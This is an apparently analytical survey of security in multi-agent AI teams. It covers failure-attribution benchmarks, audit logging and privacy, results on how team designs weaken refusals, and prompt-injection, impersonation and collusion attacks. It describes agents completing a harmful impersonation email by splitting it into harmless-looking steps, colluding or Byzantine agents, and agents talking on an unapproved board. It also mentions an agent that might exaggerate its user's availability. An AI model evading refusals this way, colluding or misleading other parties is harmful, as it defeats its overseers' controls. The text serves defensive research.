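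The first two rows come from *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the third from *ReCast* (2026), and the last two from *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). *Adaptive Influence Graphs* also includes the highest agent score for the human-designed team, 72.4%, achieved by a method called CHIEF. Small differences between papers mean little. CHIEF found the right step for the human-designed team in 29.3% of logs in one paper and about 24.1% in another. With only 58 logs, a difference of 3.4 points amounts to two logs.

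Better models explain part of the progress. Reading step by step, GPT-4o found the right step in 14.0% of the logs from algorithm-designed teams, according to Zhu and colleagues, compared with 42.4% for Claude Opus 5. Better methods also matter. Adaptive Influence Graphs reached 54.0% even with the older Claude Sonnet 4.

Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step where it went wrong, and a model can name the right agent but still misdiagnose the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of the human-designed team's logs but the right step in only 6.9%. The model often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

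Step scores should also be interpreted carefully, because mistakes occur more often at some positions in a run than at others. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone. StepFinder is designed to favour early steps, which could make it less suitable for attacks that begin late in a run.

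Good results may not carry over to other teams either. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.0% for agents and 63.3% for steps on a different benchmark. *ReCast* tested the same method on Chen and colleagues' logs, where the method found the right step in only about 31% of cases for one team and 26% for another. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution as nearly solved for the single-agent runs in a newer version of Who&When, so much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from having several agents.

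*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that people can reasonably attribute the same failure to different steps, and asks annotators to record their separate views. An attribution method can still help by proposing a shortlist of steps. StepFinder's top three suggestions included the labelled step in 60% of the algorithm-designed teams' logs and 30% of the human-designed team's. These scores are too low to justify automatically revoking an agent's access. They also come from ordinary failures, whereas an attacker may try to make another agent look responsible.

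### Which attacks leave traces

Denial of service usually leaves the clearest traces, because the log shows long messages, repeated calls and rising costs. Exfiltration is also clear when an agent sends a file to an unknown address. Poisoning, spoofing, collusion and Sybil coalitions are harder to recognise.

| Attack | What a complete log shows | What may remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration | The data, the recipient and the tool that sent it | Whether an answer to a colleague revealed too much, or several harmless answers identify someone together |
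| Poisoning | Who wrote the content and which agents later read it | Whether the content is false |
| Spoofing | A missing or invalid signature | Everything about the true sender, if the log holds only names |
| Denial of service | The messages or calls that used up the resources | Whether anybody intended it |
| Collusion | Messages on recorded channels, and each agent's actions | Whether the agents had an agreement |
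| Sybil coalition | Many identities that join or vote together | Whether they have one owner |

Collusion and Sybil coalitions leave the least conclusive traces. Suspicious conversation and harmful action don't always occur together, so an investigator needs records of both. A Sybil attacker's agents may never exchange a message, and the useful evidence may be in payment or registration records outside the team's log.

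### Reading in time, keeping enough and protecting privacy

A log can help stop an attack only if it is read in time. If Alice reads the log on Friday, she can learn why she missed Monday's meeting, but it is too late to attend. An automatic reviewer can read entries as they arrive and pause an agent before it acts. This delays each action and adds to its cost, and false alarms interrupt legitimate work. If the team takes 1,000 actions a day and the reviewer wrongly stops 1% of them, someone has to deal with ten false alarms.

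Reviewers also miss weaknesses. An automatic evaluation gave a perfect security score to all 147 unattacked runs that Bappy and colleagues studied, although 108 of them contained exploitable weaknesses. A sensible compromise is to review hard-to-undo actions, such as sending data outside the team, before they happen and the rest afterwards.

Poisoned memory can affect an agent long after the attack. In the Emergence AI experiment, an agent returned to a malicious link about 46 hours after the attack had ended, so an investigator who looked only at the previous day would have missed the cause. If a team deletes its logs after 30 days and an agent acts on a false memory 45 days after it was written, the remaining logs will show the agent reading the memory, but not who wrote it or why.

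Keeping logs for longer helps, and storage is unlikely to be the main problem. At about four bytes per token, a context of 40,000 tokens takes up roughly 160 kilobytes, so a team that calls its models 1,000 times a day and saves the full context each time would fill about 58 gigabytes in a year. The bigger problem is that the team also keeps everyone's private data for longer. The team could instead link each memory to the log entries that explain its origin, and keep those entries for as long as the memory or anything derived from it remains in use. This requires accurate provenance records from the start, and it would lose evidence that seemed irrelevant when the team deleted it.

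Even a short-lived log can be a valuable target. Alice's agent may hide her oncology appointment from the other agents, but a log of its full context would include it. Anyone with access to the log could read the private state of all ten agents.

Encryption and access rules reduce this risk. Bindschaedler and colleagues' system gives each entry its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But a court could order the operator to hand over the key from which a whole batch's keys are derived, which would open every entry in the batch. Narrow access can also make an investigator miss a connection if nobody thinks to request the entry that shows it.

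*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a way to remove old content without breaking the chain. The chain covers hashes of the content instead of the content itself, so the operator can erase the encrypted text and still prove that an entry existed and what the system decided. If the text is short, somebody might recover it by hashing likely messages and comparing the results. The operator can prevent this by adding a secret random value to the text before hashing, then erasing that value along with the text. But the team can no longer investigate what it has erased. If it removes the web page's text from the log after a month, the log will still show that Bob's agent read something before saving the closing time, but not whether the page contained the false claim.

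## How team design and ownership change the risk

A team has more channels than a single agent and usually holds more private data, so an attacker has more to exploit. But a team may include an agent that refuses a request another would have accepted. Whether a team is easier to attack than a single agent depends partly on how its designers divide the work, which agents can exchange messages, and who can read whose memory. It also depends on who owns the agents, because ownership determines who can require signatures, second opinions and logs.

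*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 designs, one of them a single agent. In every attack, a malicious user asked for something harmful, such as a phishing email. The tests included 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer, plus ordinary tasks to check that each design still worked. The agents' instructions contained no safety rules, so any refusal came from the model's own training.

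These tests measure misuse, which is not one of the six classes of attack. The user asks the team to help with something harmful, without tampering with a channel or stealing another agent's data. The results show how a design can weaken a team's refusals, but not how well it would resist poisoning, spoofing or the other attacks.

### Dividing the work

In the simplest teams, an orchestrator directs one worker. It gives the worker a general goal or a detailed plan, or it gives one step at a time and checks the result before choosing the next. In other teams, the orchestrator divides the work among specialists that each have only some of the tools. In a team of four specialists using a browser, for example, one clicks, one fills in forms, one scrolls and one opens pages.

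The table gives results for the browser tasks. "Any harm" is the share of tasks in which the agents took at least one harmful action, whether or not they finished the task.

| Design | GPT-4o: completed | GPT-4o: any harm | GPT-5.4: completed | GPT-5.4: any harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 24% | 0% | 3% |
| One worker, general goal | 5% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| One worker, detailed plan | 5% | 7% | 3% | 28% |
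| One worker, step by step | 3% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Two specialists | 38% | 58% | 1% | 2% |
| Three specialists | 27% | 52% | 3% | 5% |
| Four specialists | 31% | 53% | 3% | 6% |

With GPT-4o, specialists made the team much easier to misuse. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to what each specialist can see. Each one starts with only the orchestrator's latest instruction in its context. An instruction to type a sentence into a numbered box looks harmless, so the specialist has no reason to refuse. In one published example, a single agent refused to write an email impersonating a supplier, but the team sent it in four steps by filling in three boxes and clicking a button.

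This explanation is incomplete, because the orchestrator saw the whole request and still refused less often when it directed two specialists. GPT-4o refused 75% of the harmful tasks at the planning stage when it worked alone, 82% to 94% when it directed one worker, and 40% when it directed two specialists. The researchers suggest that orchestrators split up tasks without assessing whether the tasks are safe, which leaves no agent responsible for judging the whole request.

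Teams with one worker did better than the single agent. Completed tasks fell from 10% to between 3% and 5%, which could be partly chance. Tasks with any harm fell from 24% to 6% or 7% when the worker received a general goal or a detailed plan, a drop too large to be chance. With step-by-step delegation they fell only to 14%, which could be partly chance.

A team design that is safe with one model may be risky with another, and design still matters with a stronger model. GPT-5.4, the newest model in the study, completed at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks under any design. But when its orchestrator gave one worker a detailed plan, the agents took at least one harmful action in 28% of tasks, compared with 3% for GPT-5.4 alone. GPT-4o had looked safer under that same design than it did alone. Qwen3-VL completed more harmful browser tasks in every kind of team than it did alone.

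On the coding tasks, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful requests under any of these designs. On the 44 desktop tasks, it completed 11.4% when working alone and between 6.8% and 15.9% in teams, a difference of at most two tasks.

Other small differences need the same caution. The researchers try to explain why two specialists were riskier than three, but with 100 tasks that gap is only about 1.7 standard errors. After a first round of corrections, they checked a tenth of the remaining logs and found scoring discrepancies in 7% of that sample. They corrected those, but the unchecked logs probably contain similar errors.

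The paper also describes teams of browser specialists as both more capable and more vulnerable than a single agent, but the evidence that they are more capable is thin. The specialists completed 40 or 41 of 42 ordinary tasks, and the single agent completed 39. On coding, specialists completed fewer ordinary tasks than the single agent. A safer conclusion is that a developer who tested only ordinary browser tasks would have seen no sign of the added vulnerability.

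### Who can send messages to whom

The researchers also arranged four specialists in different topologies. In the star, an orchestrator directs the specialists. In the chain, each agent passes its result to the next in a fixed order. In the mesh, any agent can hand work to any other. The table shows the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed.

| Tasks | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
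| Browser | 10.0% | 31.0% | 16.0% | 7.0% |
| Code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

The star topology was riskiest for browser tasks, and the chain was riskiest for coding. In the coding chain, one agent designs the program, the next writes it, and two more review and test it. Hagag and colleagues think that because this order resembles normal engineering, a harmful request reaches the later agents as an ordinary specification. The chain completed 4.5 times as many harmful coding tasks as the single agent, more than the 3.8 times given in the paper's summary. It solved only one fewer of the 50 ordinary tasks than the single agent did.

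The mesh may have done well in the browser because each agent could see the user's goal and refuse independently. But it completed only 34 of the 42 ordinary tasks, so some of its apparent safety may come from poor coordination. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of topology, because the chain and the mesh have no orchestrator and their agents see different amounts of the request.

Other attacks produce different rankings. Chains were the most vulnerable when He and colleagues intercepted one agent's messages, but stars were the most vulnerable when CORBA spread a loop that blocked agents. A designer therefore has to choose a topology with particular attacks in mind.

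### Who can read whose memory

In the memory tests, agents had only their private state, could also see their own earlier reasoning, or could see every agent's actions and reasoning. GPT-4o agents arranged in a star completed 31%, 32% and 33% of harmful browser tasks in these respective settings. Sharing everything did not reduce harmful completions, which suggests that seeing too little was not the only reason specialists failed to refuse. However, the shared history may not have included the user's original request.

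On coding tasks, full sharing raised the rate in the star from 17.5% to 23.8% and lowered it in the mesh from 20.6% to 15.0%. Hagag and colleagues interpret these as opposite effects of memory, but neither change exceeds about 1.4 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent. Shared memory had its clearest effect on useful work, raising the number of ordinary tasks the browser mesh completed from 34 to 41 out of 42.

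Shared memory is therefore useful, and the study gives little reason to avoid it for fear of misuse. Leaks and poisoning are stronger reasons to limit it. The scheduling team could share a list of agreed bookings, which everyone needs, and keep the reasons for those bookings in private memory.

### Comparing one attack with another

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for attacks on agent teams, covers more of the six classes. It contains 300 attacks of six types and 100 harmless tasks. Each team has four agents and works in education, finance, healthcare, law or news. The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B.

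Two of the attacks are direct and indirect prompt injection. In a third, impersonation, the attacker adds to the user's request a false claim that someone in authority wants the task done. The other three change the instructions of agents inside the team. A Byzantine agent produces wrong or nonsensical output, contradicting agents with similar jobs give conflicting information, and colluding agents pursue a malicious goal together.

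The table shows success rates averaged across all ten models in the November 2025 version of the paper. The teams use three designs from the AutoGen framework.

| Attack | Central orchestrator | Agents take fixed turns | Each agent chooses the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| Impersonation | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Indirect injection | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
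| Contradicting agents | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

Impersonation, in which a user's request claims an administrator's approval, was among the most successful attacks. It differs from spoofing as defined here because no agent poses as another. Software that looks up approvals in a separate record could reject the user's claim without relying on the model's judgement.

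The table doesn't show that collusion is a minor threat. A direct injection succeeds when an agent uses the malicious tool named in the instruction. In the collusion tests, often only one of the colluding agents completed its part, which lowered the score. The attacks also require different access. Someone who can alter a user's request may be unable to alter an agent's instructions, and the success rates don't reflect how hard either kind of access is to get.

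Under the same indirect injection attacks, teams with an orchestrator were compromised about half as often as other teams. The attack success rate against GPT-4o teams was 8% with an orchestrator, 50% with fixed turns and 38% when each agent chose the next. The orchestrated GPT-4o team also completed the most harmless tasks, so its low attack success rate was probably not due to general incompetence. Incompetence is a more plausible explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, which completed only 26% of harmless tasks with an orchestrator and 57% with fixed turns. An orchestrator may therefore help against planted text, even though it made browser misuse easier when it directed specialists.

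A team's safety depends on its software as well as its topology, though the evidence for the software's effect is limited. Kavathekar and colleagues report higher safety scores for teams built with a second framework, CrewAI, than for their AutoGen counterparts, but much of the difference comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which refused far more often in CrewAI. For the other six models tested in both frameworks, teams with an orchestrator averaged about 30 points out of 100 in CrewAI and 31 in AutoGen. Teams with a fixed order still scored higher in CrewAI, with 27 points compared with 21 in AutoGen.

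TAMAS compares teams with one another, so it cannot show whether a team is easier to attack than a single agent. All the models it tested are also now old.

### Three levels of common governance

A good design protects a team only if somebody can make every agent follow it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance by the minimum set of rules that binds any two interacting agents. At the first level, one organisation governs every agent. At the second, several organisations accept shared rules, which they agree among themselves or a platform sets. At the third, an open environment, no authority or agreement covers all the agents.

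The table applies these levels to the three general defences.

| Defence | One owner | Several owners, agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The owner can require it of every agent | The agreement can require it, with a shared service for checking identities | Each owner can identify its own agents and refuse to deal with unidentified ones |
| Redundancy | The owner chooses how many agents check an answer and which models they use | Each owner chooses for its own agents, and the agreement can require the others to disclose their models | Each owner can rely only on checks by its own agents |
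| Logging | The owner can record the whole team | Each owner records its own agents, and the agreement can require records that fit together | Each owner can record only its own side |

The framework is based on research and conversations with firms. It identifies who can act, but nobody has measured how much the risk changes when the same team moves from one level to another.

### The scheduling team under one owner

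If all ten users work for one company that runs their agents and the board, the company can give each agent its own key and link each key to a named person. It can also have two agents with different models check that a room is free, and it can log every message. If Bob's agent starts a helper to search for rooms, the helper needs its own identity too. The helper should also stop when Bob's agent stops, or it could keep booking rooms with nobody in charge.

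An owner may not use this power well. OpenAI owned all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, yet they communicated for days on a board that OpenAI had not approved.

A company can also leave this level without noticing. If Alice's agent emails an outside guest to suggest a time, and the guest's own AI assistant replies, the team now includes an agent that the company doesn't govern. Reid and colleagues warn that organisations may misclassify systems this way when they expect a human on the other side.

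### The scheduling team under shared rules

Now suppose the ten people work for three companies on a joint project. Alice's company cannot force the others to sign their messages or keep logs, so the project agreement has to require both. Without matching records, an investigator tracing a wrong booking may have to stop where the request crossed from one company to another.

The companies also have to agree on what their messages mean. One company's agent may use "confirmed" for a slot it is only holding, while another's uses it for a final booking. The two agents will then act on different schedules, even if the message has a valid signature and the correct format.

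Redundancy is harder because a company may not know whether the other companies' agents run on the same model as its own. The companies also have different interests, so an agent may exaggerate how busy its user is to get a better slot, perhaps without being told to. Reid and colleagues suggest setting standards of conduct and testing the agents together, since no company alone can evaluate the whole team.

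Privacy mistakes are harder to undo when agents belong to different companies, because Alice's company cannot erase what the others have learned. Alice's agent might try to be helpful by explaining that 14:00 is impossible because Bob is away. Even if it gives no reasons, it may refuse every Thursday afternoon, and the other companies' agents could infer that Alice has a regular commitment.

### The scheduling team in the open

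Finally, suppose anyone's agent may contact the team and ask for a meeting. Alice's company can give its own agents credentials that outsiders can check, and it can refuse to deal with agents that have none, but it cannot make anyone else adopt the same standard. Many people run agents on their own computers, with no organisation to issue credentials. Withdrawing a credential is difficult because no central service can notify everyone who might accept it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are inconvenient for agents that run for months.

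The company cannot tell whether outside agents share an owner, a model or a source, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Linking each agent to its owner would help only where the owners take part.

Reid and colleagues describe two ways to operate in an open environment. A company can join voluntary identity and reputation systems, which are still immature, or it can limit what its agent can do. For example, Alice's company could let outside agents choose from a short list of free slots through a fixed form with no free-text field. Her agent would not read their messages or explain why other times are unavailable, so outsiders would have little opportunity to plant instructions or extract private details. They could still fill the calendar with false bookings unless the company limited how many it accepts. Her agent would also lose the ability to negotiate a time that isn't on the list.
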